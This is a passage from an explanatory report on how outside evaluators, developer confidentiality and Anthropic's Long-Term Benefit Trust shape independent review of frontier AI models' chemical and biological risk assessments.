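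Contractors and research groups respond to the concern about money mainly by promising independence. RAND states that its clients, donors and grantors have "no influence over research findings or recommendations". SecureBio refuses funding that depends on results and publishes its own reports. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, SecureBio disclosed that a version without safeguards had outperformed every earlier model on a DNA screening test. Such disclosures are better evidence of independence than a promise because readers can compare them with the developer's account.

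Evaluators still depend on developers for access. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the system began to answer after one short reasoning step instead of a long series of searches, and its scores on two tests fell. Outside evaluators can do little about such a change unless the developer explains it or gives them more time.

Confidentiality limits what readers can check. Anthropic withheld some of its thresholds and results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it shared the complete assessment with its red-teaming and testing partners. It also withheld details of its Opus 4 threat models to avoid encouraging misuse. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on ChatGPT agent's safeguards because the full version contained information that could help attackers.

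Those are good reasons to withhold test questions, details of agents and weaknesses in filters, but much weaker reasons to withhold how many experts thought a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, or what an internal critic concluded. Neither company published such a count for any of the four decisions. Anthropic came closer with Mythos 5.1 when it reported its experts' ratings on a five-point scale, which shows that developers can disclose this kind of disagreement without revealing how to build a weapon.

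Anthropic says that it ran most of its tests of Mythos 5 in-house and that outside evaluators' findings contributed to its decisions. Critics think outside evaluators should do more than contribute. *Review of the CB risk determination*, the outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, calls for independent assessments of every major release.

On April 29, 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. This gives a body other than management some say over who checks the company's work.

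The power is limited in practice because it applies to risk reports, and Anthropic can announce a decision before the relevant report appears. Anthropic published its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 in a system card at launch and promised a fuller account in a later risk report. A review of that report could lead Anthropic to change its safeguards or its next decision, but the public would already have been using Fable 5.
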